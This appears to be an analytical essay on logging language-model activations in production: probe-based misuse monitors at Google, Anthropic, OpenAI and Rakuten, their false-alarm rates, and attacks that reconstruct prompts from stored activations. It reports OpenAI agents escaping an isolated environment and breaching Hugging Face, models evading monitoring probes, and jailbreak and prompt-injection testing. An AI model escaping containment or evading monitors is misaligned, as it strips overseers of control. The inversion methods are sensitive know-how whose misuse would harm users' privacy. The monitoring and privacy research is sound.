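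Much of the work was in getting Goodfire's program to return every vector to its document, because SGLang joins tokens from unrelated documents into one long batch and splits long documents into chunks. A sorting error in a research dataset spoils some training data, but in a live service it could put one customer's activations in another customer's file, and nobody would notice the mistake by looking at the numbers.

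Goodfire later built its steering software on top of the harvesting code. This software let the engineers strengthen or weaken a concept while the model was reasoning. DMI-Lib's developers also plan to add steering. A company that installs a system for recording activations may therefore already have most of what it needs to change them, and users who agreed to the recording would not necessarily agree to the changes.

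### GitLab's switch for text logs

Companies already use remote switches to log selected customers' text. GitLab, a platform on which programmers store and edit code, controls its AI logs with a feature flag, a setting that changes how software behaves without a new release. *LLM logging*, GitLab's guide for its developers, calls the flag "expanded_ai_logging". The log records each event either way, but it includes optional details such as the prompt only if the flag is on for the user who makes the request.

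The guide forbids logging users' input and complete prompts "unless explicitly permitted". It doesn't specify who gives permission or mention notifying users when someone switches on their flag. Still, it gives developers a default and a rule that a reviewer could check the code against.

Customers who run GitLab on their own servers have more control. GitLab's *Logs for self-hosted models* explains that an administrator can turn on data collection in the settings. If the customer also runs the gateway that passes requests to the models, prompts and answers stay on the customer's machines. If GitLab runs the gateway, the setting shares usage data with GitLab but doesn't turn on detailed logs there.

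Even so, the documentation is unclear about what happens by default. According to one passage, the log file captures nothing while data collection is off. According to another, the file receives all prompts and outputs when the gateway is self-hosted, and turning on collection only adds debugging details. An administrator can find out which is true by reading the file, but this wouldn't work with a file of activations.

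### Missing safeguards and unknown practice

DMI-Lib has no comparable rule about permission. In the main text of their paper, Yu and colleagues describe no access control, no approval by a second person before a rule takes effect, and no notice to users. They also describe no expiry date for stored activations, no history of earlier rules, and no signature or commitment that would reveal later changes to the database. These omissions are normal for research software, and an operator could add several of the safeguards. The labels would already let the operator find and delete one user's activations.

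Some safeguards designed for text would be hard to apply to activations. *Privacy-Preserving Structured Logging Architecture for Semantic Artifacts in Machine Learning Inference Systems*, an anonymous proposal for logging models' written reasoning, would sort records by sensitivity, restrict and log access to the most sensitive ones, and delete those with personal identifiers sooner. The sorting relies on searching for names and sensitive words, which doesn't work on vectors, so an operator would have to classify activations by the text they came from or treat all of them as sensitive.

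The lack of an expiry date matters because stored activations can help train new models, not only draft models. Yu and colleagues used a large model's internal states to train smaller ones, which scored two to three percentage points higher on a test of common sense than models trained only on the large model's final outputs. They used a public dataset rather than customers' activations, but they recommend storing the states once and reusing them for every later training run.

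Developers use activations from real traffic. Blum and colleagues cite Google's work on probes that detect misuse of its public Gemini models. They also cite Anthropic's evaluation, on production traffic, of a series of classifiers that sends only suspicious requests on to the more demanding probes. Both cases involve computing scores from activations, which doesn't require storing them, so neither shows that Google or Anthropic keeps customers' raw activations.

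Some people outside the big laboratories also want live capture. In *Is there a hook/flag to capture activation statistics during inference*, a question on vLLM's forum, a user asks how to collect activation statistics from "real customer traffic" to compress a model with less loss of quality. The user wants the typical size of the numbers in each layer, which would reveal much less about any one customer than the vectors themselves. The user doesn't mention whether the customers would know about the collection.

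## Activation probes as triggers, and how many harmless conversations they catch

DMI-Lib's rules select requests by their wording or their sender. A probe would let an operator select them by meaning, for example by keeping every conversation whose activations resemble those of requests for help with a cyberattack. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Japanese technology company Rakuten have run activation probes on real traffic or on their own agents. Their published accounts describe using probes to detect and block, but not to choose which conversations to save. Saving the conversations a probe flags would take little work, since the system has already picked them out. Avoiding harmless ones would be harder. Harmful conversations are very rare, so even an accurate probe flags mostly harmless ones.

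### From an activation to a score

A linear probe, the simplest kind, can score each token separately. For the vector *h*ₜ at token *t*, it takes a weighted sum *z*ₜ and passes it through the sigmoid σ:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

Engineers call the weighted sum *z*ₜ a logit. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05. A higher alarm threshold produces fewer false alarms but also fewer detections.

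The vector can come from one layer, or from several layers joined end to end. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared probes on different numbers of layers in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and got the best results using every layer. Even such a probe needs very little computation. They estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate checker the size of Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion.

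Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation, but the probe has to score each token as it appears. Suppose two conversations open with the same question about chlorine, and only one goes on to ask for a weapon. Ordinary training would push the scores for the shared opening towards 0.5, since one of the two conversations is labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss in proportion to e raised to that average. Positions with low logits then have little effect on the total loss, while a high logit in a harmless conversation increases it sharply.

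### One decision from thousands of scores

A long conversation produces thousands of scores, and the operator needs a rule for combining them. The simplest is the mean, which dilutes short harmful passages. If 50 tokens in a text of 10,000 have a logit of 4 and the others have −2, the mean is −1.97, so the text looks harmless.

A moving average gives recent tokens more weight:

*m*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*m*ₜ₋₁

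The system raises an alarm if *m* ever crosses the threshold. Anthropic's design uses this rule because the server has to store only one number between tokens.

Other rules are learned or more selective. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. A MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. A third design computes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested all of these on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, looking for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and then tried them on long ones, many with hundreds of thousands of tokens.

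| Rule for combining scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average, linear probe | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Depending on the rule, a trigger can record almost no harmless prompts or one in seven. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

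A harmful request can also be spread over several turns that each look innocent. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) studies attempts to coax private information out of an AI agent. It measures how far the model's activations drift from turn to turn towards those typical of a privacy violation. The filter uses one vector from each turn, so a server running it would have to keep or recompute those vectors until the conversation ended. NeuroFilter is a research prototype, and the paper doesn't describe an archive of flagged conversations.

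### Google's cascade for Gemini

In a cascade, a cheap probe decides what a costlier classifier examines. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds:

1. If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
2. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.
3. If the score lies between them, a language model examines the prompt and decides.

A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error are wide. It cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. "Error" here is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

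Error rates varied widely between kinds of prompt. The probe the researchers selected, which uses the highest ten-token average, flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as how a famous break-in worked. It missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. Flash missed fewer of the last two kinds of attack but flagged 14% of the harmless cybersecurity questions. Both methods are therefore most likely to raise false alarms about people who study or defend computer systems.

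Google has since added probes for detecting cyber misuse to the public version of Gemini. The error rates above come from test datasets, so rates in live use may differ. The tests also covered only users' prompts, not the model's answers.

When a score crosses the threshold, Google's system can apply what Kramár and colleagues call a "misuse mitigation" instead of continuing its answer. They don't report that Google stores the flagged prompt, its score or its activations. However, the training and test sets included stored user prompts, chosen at random and with personal details removed, and the researchers ran such prompts through the model to obtain activations. Some users' text was therefore used to develop the probe without any probe having flagged it.

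### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's cascade protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score crosses a threshold, a second classifier, made by further training the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the prompt and answer together. The final logit combines both results:

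*z*(final) = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

Cunningham and colleagues tested this on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means the system runs without acting on its results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. They don't report how many flagged exchanges were harmful, so 0.05% is not strictly a false-alarm rate, although most of those exchanges were probably harmless.

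The paper compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the original version of Anthropic's classifiers. However, the paper's later implementation of that original design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and a cascade of two language models without a probe refused 0.036%. The probe's clearest advantage is therefore that it requires less computation. The new system needs 3.5% as much computation as the older design, while the cascade without a probe needs 27.8%.

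It also held up well against attack. In about 1,700 hours and some 198,000 attempts, testers found one attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions, and none that obtained all eight. However, the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. During development, the team also found that ordinary software bugs could make it possible to bypass the classifiers.

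The paper covers escalation and refusal but not the storage of flagged traffic. Separate rules determine how long Anthropic keeps flagged conversations. If an operator added a recorder to a system like this, placing it after the probe would store about 110 times as many exchanges as placing it after the final decision.

The team didn't need an archive of activations to build the probes either. They recomputed the activations during training because saving and reloading them took far longer. This weakens one argument for storing users' activations.

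### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that activation classifiers check every token the monitored models write and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The whole system adds an estimated 20% to the computation it monitors. Most of that presumably goes to the later stages, since a probe needs little computation.

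NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives the order of the stages, as described in a 29 October post by OpenAI. Probes come first, and OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can reconstruct the full sequence of events. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Activity from its most advanced training runs and from its employees' use of Codex, its coding assistant, goes straight to the reviewer.

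Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI must therefore have kept a detailed record of what its agents did. But that record covered the company's own agents rather than customers' chats, and the replay doesn't show that a probe triggered the recording or that OpenAI saved raw activations.

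OpenAI has since extended monitoring to most of its internal and external deployments, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The statement refers to monitoring in general, which may involve only checking a model's written reasoning and actions, without a probe.

### Probes that find personal data

Rakuten uses probes to find personal information in messages to its AI agents and remove it before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the system, which the two companies developed together. The probes use activations from a smaller "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes each message in parallel with the model that answers the user. A sparse autoencoder breaks these activations into interpretable components, and a classifier then labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or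 none of these.

Goodfire trained the probes only on messages that a language model made up, to keep customers' personal details out of training. The main concern was therefore recall, the share of real items that a detector finds, when the probes were used on real messages in English and Japanese. Probes based on the autoencoder handled this change better than probes on raw activations. A smaller language model trained for the task matched the autoencoder probes at finding each item's exact boundaries, and beat them when finding half of an item was enough.

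The system scored 96% on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of detections that are correct. The same Llama model scored 51% when the researchers asked it to find the personal data. The system was also between 10 and 500 times cheaper than prompting larger language models with comparable accuracy. Once the sidecar is running, more probes can be added at almost no extra cost.

Because these probes label individual tokens, an operator could use them to redact a log, keeping a flagged conversation but deleting the customer's address. The same labels could also trigger recording of messages that contain an address. Goodfire describes only the filtering, not any storage of the detected items or their activations. Rakuten must have kept some real messages as text, at least long enough to test the probes on them.

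### Ten million conversations a day

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its probe flags 90% of the harmful conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones, and the service records everything the probe flags.

harmful conversations recorded = 100 × 0.9 = 90

harmless conversations recorded = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one in a hundred recorded conversations is harmful, even though the probe wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. That assumed rate is also optimistic for a single probe. Google's selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, and at that rate the service would record about 70,000 harmless conversations a day.

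Suppose the service adds a second classifier, which also detects 90% of harmful conversations and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and records only the conversations that both classifiers flag. If the two classifiers make errors independently, the service records 81 harmful conversations (90 × 0.9) and about 100 harmless ones (10,000 × 0.01). Independence means that the second classifier is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation if the first has flagged it.

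That assumption is doubtful, because a chemistry student's question about nerve agents could easily fool both.

| Stage | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| After the probe | 90 | about 10,000 |
| After both stages, independent errors | 81 | about 100 |
| After both stages, if the second passes on 20% of the probe's false alarms | 81 | about 2,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than two separate classifiers did. This supports combining a probe with a classifier, but they measured the agreement on jailbreak attempts. The result doesn't establish how often the two would wrongly flag the same harmless conversations, which determines the size of the archive.

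Storing fewer conversations doesn't reduce the number examined by as much. In the two-stage version, the second classifier still examines about 10,000 harmless conversations a day, and the probe scores all 10 million. A random sample like OpenAI's, taking 5% of the conversations the probe didn't flag, would add another 500,000 a day and find one missed harmful conversation every two days on average. Such a sample is valuable for estimating what the probe misses, but the operator has no reason to keep most of it.

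A trigger also makes raw activations practical to store. Activations from all layers of a large model take up roughly a gigabyte per conversation, so logging 10 million conversations a day would require 10 petabytes of storage daily, while logging only 10,000 flagged ones would require 10 terabytes.

Someone who has three conversations a day has about 1,100 a year. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance that the service records at least one of them is about two in three, again assuming independent errors. In practice, the recordings would be concentrated among people whose work resembles what the probe is meant to detect, and most other users would never appear in the archive.

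### When a 10% budget becomes 18.7%

An operator who wants a particular false-alarm rate has to choose a threshold using past data, and the rate may not hold on new data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested this step, which most studies of probes skip. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor that combined text and activations reached an AUROC of 0.957 at spotting high-stakes prompts, but it detected only 64% of them at a threshold set to allow at most 5% false alarms.

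Gao tested a monitor on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an AI agent finds hostile instructions hidden in a tool's output. The monitor used activations from Qwen2.5-7B, taken just after the model received that output, to predict whether the agent would carry out the instructions. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and it counted as a false alarm if the monitor went off during any attempt in which the agent behaved safely.

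Gao set the threshold on 100 separate cases, aiming to keep false alarms below 10%. In the test, the activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the two sets of cases had been alike, a rate this high would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time, so the test cases must have differed from the first 100. A text-only monitor did slightly worse, at 20%, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to activations. With a stricter limit of 5%, the activation monitor raised no false alarms but detected only 2 of the 38 successful attacks.

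The test was small, with only 38 cases of a successful attack. Gao had planned for at least 40 and therefore labels the result "support-insufficient". It is still good evidence that a false-alarm budget can be exceeded in practice, but it doesn't reliably indicate how far another operator would exceed theirs.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten steps in a task, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one is

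1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 40.1%

If a probe wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless ten-step tasks and 64.2% of harmless 20-step tasks. If the errors are not independent, the figure for ten steps can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A company that announces a 5% rate per step and records the whole task after any alarm could therefore be recording two in five harmless ten-step tasks.

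Gao also gives the smallest number of independent harmless examples needed to set a threshold with 95% confidence. For a 5% budget, it is 59. For the 0.1% in the calculation above, the same formula gives 2,995, and those examples would have to resemble the traffic the service later receives. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 suitable examples, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

An acceptable average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. At the 5% budget, the text monitor raised two false alarms on AgentDojo, both in tasks involving the messaging service Slack, so its false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on the Slack tasks. Gao recommends restricting access to monitoring logs and keeping as little as possible.

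Models can sometimes alter the activations a probe reads. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related precaution, which was to modify a monitoring classifier so that training wouldn't encourage the model to evade it.

### Whether the original activations are needed

An operator that records flagged conversations still has to decide whether to keep activations or only text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this. In its main experiment, four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters judged whether the writer of an online story was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. A monitor then predicted whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitors were small sets of extra weights that could use everything the model had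 computed about the exchange, so they were more powerful than linear probes.

The researchers trained some monitors on the model's original computations and others on computations from altered versions of the exchange, then tested how well each predicted the original behaviour. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 with the original computations. It was between 0.95 and 0.97 with the same words packed into a single message or with an extra instruction placed in front, and between 0.87 and 0.91 with a paraphrase of the user's message. AUROC was at most 0.014 higher with the original computations than with the best alternative, though the original computations helped more when rewording the question changed the model's answer.

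Oldfield and colleagues obtained even the "original" computations by replay, which worked almost as well as using the cache from the live run. Storing raw activations therefore adds little to monitoring if the operator already keeps the exact text and the model. The evidence covers one-word answers without written reasoning, and the results could differ for long agent tasks.

The result for paraphrases points to a problem with redacting logs. Once an operator has replaced a customer's name and address, replaying the log no longer reproduces the original activations exactly. The loss of accuracy may be small for most probes, since deleting a phone number changes a text much less than rewording it does, but these studies did not measure it. An operator that wants both a redacted log and accurate later analysis may be tempted to store the original activations too, but these may still contain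 the details it removed from the text.

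## Experiments that recover text and personal traits from activations

Since 2025, researchers have recovered short prompts word for word from the activations of a single layer in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and most of the words in long prompts from a 70-billion-parameter model. Their methods need a vector for every token, and the best ones also need the model's weights, which the operator always has. A log that stores a vector for every token is therefore no less sensitive than a log of the text. It is more defensible to call a single score less sensitive than text, and the question remains open for records in between, such as one vector per conversation.

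### Why different prompts leave different activations

It was reasonable to expect that activations lose information, because many steps inside a transformer do. One common step subtracts the average of a vector's numbers from each of them, so adding 5 to every number beforehand changes nothing. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that these losses almost never make two prompts indistinguishable. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. If *r*(*s*) is the vector at the last token of prompt *s*, their result is that, with probability one,

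*s* ≠ *s′* implies *r*(*s*) ≠ *r*(*s′*)

The proof has three steps.

1. The vector depends smoothly on the model's weights, and so does the distance between the vectors of two prompts. A function this smooth (mathematicians call it real-analytic) is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. A dart thrown at random has zero probability of landing exactly on the curve.
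2. The distance is not zero for all weights, because some weights separate the two prompts. If they differ at the last token, it is enough to switch off the layers, so that the final vector simply encodes that token and its position. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first difference into the final vector.
3. Training starts from random weights, and a step of gradient descent, the usual training method, can't squeeze a region with volume onto the thin set. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

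The proof covers models that generate text from left to right, use smooth functions inside their layers, and start from weights drawn from a continuous distribution. Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for example by giving two words identical vectors in the input table. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, since arbitrary input vectors may produce the same output. They are invertible when the inputs are limited to real text.

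The theorem also assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. The vector therefore can't have a different value for every possible prompt longer than about 3,900 tokens, although nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish. In practice, recovering the text depends on whether the vectors of real prompts are far enough apart to remain distinct after rounding.

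Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on 100,000 passages from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code. Among some 5 billion pairs, no two vectors came within a millionth of each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, so later layers separated the prompts better. For two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This produced more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision.

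### Recovering a prompt token by token

To reconstruct a prompt, the SipIt algorithm needs the model's weights and the vector for every token at one known layer. It relies on each token's vector depending only on that token and the ones before it. In the prompt "I owe tax", for example, the vector for "owe" depends on "I" and "owe" but not on "tax".

1. SipIt runs candidate first tokens through the model and compares each result with the first stored vector. Only "I" matches.
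2. It fixes "I" and tries candidates for the second token until "owe" reproduces the second vector.
3. It continues in the same way to the end of the prompt.

Recovering a 50-token prompt one token at a time from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes at most 6.4 million trials, whereas the number of possible whole prompts has 256 digits. SipIt saves more time by using the model's gradients to decide which candidates to try first. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense.

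*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar attack on models whose weights are public. According to their preprint, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), a language model first ranks candidate tokens by how likely they are to come next, so the attack has to test only about 100 candidates per token. A 50-token prompt takes around two minutes. Because GPU calculations vary slightly from run to run, the attack accepts a candidate if its vector is close enough to the stored one.

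The researchers tested the attack on six layers of each model, using 1,000 web texts cut to at most 50 tokens. They recovered every text perfectly from Gemma 2 2B, and between 99.7% and 100% of them from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer. The few mistakes mostly involved odd formatting or accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". In a smaller test, the attack also worked on prompts longer than 200 tokens.

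These attacks need only one layer of the residual stream for each token of a request, which several capture tools already save. The key-value caches that servers keep for speed are no safer. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites earlier work, KV-Cloak, which found that a provider can recover a prompt from a single layer's cache.

### Longer prompts, larger models and attackers without the weights

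*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adjusts the whole prompt at once. The attacker runs blank input vectors through the model, compares the result with the stored activations, and changes the vectors to reduce the difference. After thousands of rounds, the attacker replaces each vector with the closest real token. Using activations from the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the attack recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt with an F1 score of 87%.

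| Experiment | Model | What the attacker has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits | Weights, one layer | All tokens of 10-token prompts |
| Thomas and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Weights, one layer | 99.7–100% of prompts of up to 50 tokens |
| Dong and colleagues, adjusting the inputs | Llama 3.3 70B | Weights, middle layer | F1 of 88% on long mental-health prompts |
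| Dong and colleagues, trained translator | Llama 3.3 70B | Sample activations, no weights | F1 of 91% on mental-health prompts, 60% on coding prompts |

The attack recovered more from the larger model than from the 8-billion-parameter one under the same settings, possibly because the larger model's wider vectors retain more information. It also took seven times as long and ten times as much memory. The method was less effective on deeper layers. On short prompts to a 32-layer Llama 2 model, it recovered the exact text in 53% of cases from layer 2, 32% from layer 16 and 4% from the last layer. Depth hardly affected the token-by-token attacks, so the decline is probably due to a weakness of this method rather than the loss of the text from the activations. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also adjusted inputs gradually, fixing each token only at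 the end of its search. They conclude that GPT-2's last-layer activations are as sensitive as the original text.

An attacker without the weights can treat recovering text from activations as a translation problem. Dong and colleagues trained a translation model on about 9,500 general prompts paired with their activations, then used it on new activations. It did much worse on coding prompts than on mental-health prompts because few of its training examples resembled coding prompts. If the target model is derived from a known public one, an attacker can instead train the public model to imitate the target and attack the imitation. This worked poorly, with an F1 of 43% at best.

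The translator requires activations for texts that the attacker already knows. An outside auditor allowed to query the model could collect them, but a thief who stole an archive from a closed model usually could not. However, if the operator had deleted only part of the text from the archive, the thief could use the remaining text and its activations as examples for recovering the rest.

Reconstructions can contain significant errors. In one case, the input-adjusting attack turned a user's "friend" into a "boyfriend" because the two words have similar input vectors. The translator sometimes left out whole sentences. Only someone who has the weights can check a reconstruction by running it through the model and comparing activations. Without that check, a fluent but false transcript could end up as evidence against a customer.

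A record with only the final vector of a conversation is harder to attack. That vector almost certainly identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the text from it to future work. Other attacks try to recover the prompt's meaning rather than its exact text. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a decoder for Llama 3.2 1B that expands one vector of 2,048 numbers into 48 shorter pieces of information and writes a prompt from them. The decoder was trained on data from running 2.68 million prompts through the public model. Anyone can produce such data for a model with public weights, so preparing an attack takes modest resources.

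### Turning activations into descriptions

Some researchers translate activations into ordinary sentences with a second language model, which I will call the describer. It receives an activation vector and writes text about it.

For example, an analyst could give it a vector from the middle of a conversation and ask what the user is worried about. Unlike a probe, it needs no list of properties chosen in advance, and its answers are readable.

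It is doubtful whether the descriptions report what the first model computed. Researchers who examined popular methods found that a describer can do well on the usual tests without access to the first model's activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected what the describer had learned in its own training. Suppose a user mentions a small town and the description adds that the town has a large refinery. The first model may have represented the refinery, or the describer may have added it from its own training.

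This objection weakens such descriptions as evidence about a model's reasoning, but it does little to reduce the risk to users. A description that only repeats information from the prompt still discloses the prompt, and a description that adds information from elsewhere puts statements into the record that neither the user nor the first model made.

### Guesses about the user

Researchers have also trained probes to read a chatbot's estimate of its user's age, gender, education and income from its activations. The method is the same as for detecting misuse, except that the labels on the training conversations describe the speaker. The probe's score measures how closely the activations resemble those from speakers with a given label, so it does not establish the user's actual traits. For example, a daughter who asks about her father's pension might produce activations typical of a retired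 man. If the training conversations contain stereotypes, the probe can learn them.

A probe that assigned the right age group to 90% of a million users would still put the wrong age group in 100,000 people's records. Those people would have no reason to suspect the error, because they never stated their age and wouldn't find it in a copy of their chats. An operator with stored activations could also train another probe years later and add a new trait to the records.

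Personal information can leak from much less than a full vector. *SparLeak* (2026) studies sparse attention, which saves computation by having each token draw on only the most relevant earlier tokens, here the top 10%. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model a fixed medical prompt of about 2,000 tokens and changed only the illness in the user's input, for instance from obesity to asthma. The model then selected noticeably different parts of the fixed prompt. A log of the selected positions could therefore help someone infer a user's illness, even if the log contained none of the user's words. The experiment tested for information stated in the input, not traits the model had inferred.

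### Keeping less of the record

Storing only a single score per conversation protects the text best, because a 16-bit score has at most 65,536 possible values, far too few to encode a conversation. But an investigator then can't reanalyse anything later.

Storing a 16-bit score for every token could reveal far more than storing one per conversation. Identifying any token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, and ordinary text is predictable enough to need far fewer per token. Thomas and colleagues consider it plausible that their attack would work on random one-number summaries of each vector, though they didn't test it. They prove that for vectors of 4,096 numbers and weights drawn from a standard bell curve, the gap between two summaries is at least 1/64 of the total difference between the vectors about 32% of the time. A probe's weights aren't random, so its scores may reveal less.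 An operator who relies on scores to protect privacy should still store only one per conversation.

Keeping a single layer saves storage but does not protect against the token-by-token attacks, which use only one layer. Anyone who recovers the exact text can also run it through the model again to obtain the activations from all the other layers. Keeping one layer also means the investigator cannot directly use probes that need several.

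Averaging the vectors over a conversation removes the separate positions that these attacks match one by one. It also prevents an investigator from finding the passage that raised an alarm. However, Dong and colleagues point to earlier work that reconstructed text from sentence embeddings, which are usually averages of this kind. Unlike chatbots, embedding models are trained to summarise a text's meaning, so averages of a chatbot's activations may be harder to invert. This possibility is worth testing, but it is a weak reason to publish the averages or keep them indefinitely.

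### Noise and compression

Thomas and colleagues measured how well their attack worked after various changes to Gemma 2 2B. The table gives results for the easiest of the six layers to attack. ROUGE-L measures the overlap between the recovered and original texts, and a score of 1 means they are identical.

| Change | ROUGE-L | Model's benchmark score, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% |
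| Slight noise in the input vectors | 0.93 | 101% |
| Ten times as much noise | 0.91 | 6% |
| Random vector in front of the prompt | 0.93 | 103% |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 0.89 | 98% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.88 | 92% |

The stronger noise made the model nearly useless but left most of the text recoverable. SipIt was also fully accurate on two models compressed to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt tolerates any error smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. In both studies the researchers compressed the model's weights, so the results don't directly measure the effect of storing the activations themselves at lower precision.

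Slight noise was much more effective when the researchers also shuffled the numbers within the vectors. ROUGE-L fell to 0.07, while the model's performance stayed normal. Shuffling alone gave no protection, and the same attack broke three published privacy schemes that relied on shuffling. Thomas and colleagues caution that an improved attack might also defeat the combination. The operator of a log would need the shuffling key to use any probe, so the method could protect users only from people without the key.

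Differential privacy is a formal way to decide how much noise to add. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two inputs *x* and *x′* that should be hard to tell apart and any set *S* of possible outputs,

P(*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*x′*) ∈ *S*)

At ε = 0.1, seeing the output can change the odds between the two inputs by at most about 10%. Dong and colleagues added noise of this kind to the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. At ε = 5,000, the model lost only a little accuracy and their translator worked as well as before. The odds can then change by a factor of up to e^5,000, a number with more than 2,000 digits, so the guarantee offers no practical protection. Values of ε low enough to hinder the translator made the model almost useless. Their other attack, which adjusts the inputs, failed even at the highest ε they tried, so a defence that stops one attack may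 do nothing against another.

These experiments added noise to activations that the model then used to produce its answer. An operator who only keeps a log could add noise to the stored copy instead, leaving the customer's answer unchanged. This would allow much more noise but make later probes less accurate. Whether any level of noise can prevent inversion and still leave probes accurate is an open question. A fair test would let the attacker prepare for the noise. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) does this by training some of its inversion models on noisy vectors.

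A defense that does well against one attack may fail against others. *PrivacyRestore* (2024), a scheme for hiding private details from the company that runs the model, reports ROUGE-L scores below 0.09 for an attack on hidden states at three layers. That attack used an older Llama model to guess the text, and the token-by-token methods came later. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) trains small additions to a model's early layers against a stronger adversary, one that knows all the weights, including those of the additions. The additions are meant to hide the prompt while preserving the model's predictions, but probes trained on the original model might no longer work on the altered activations.

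### Encryption and early deletion

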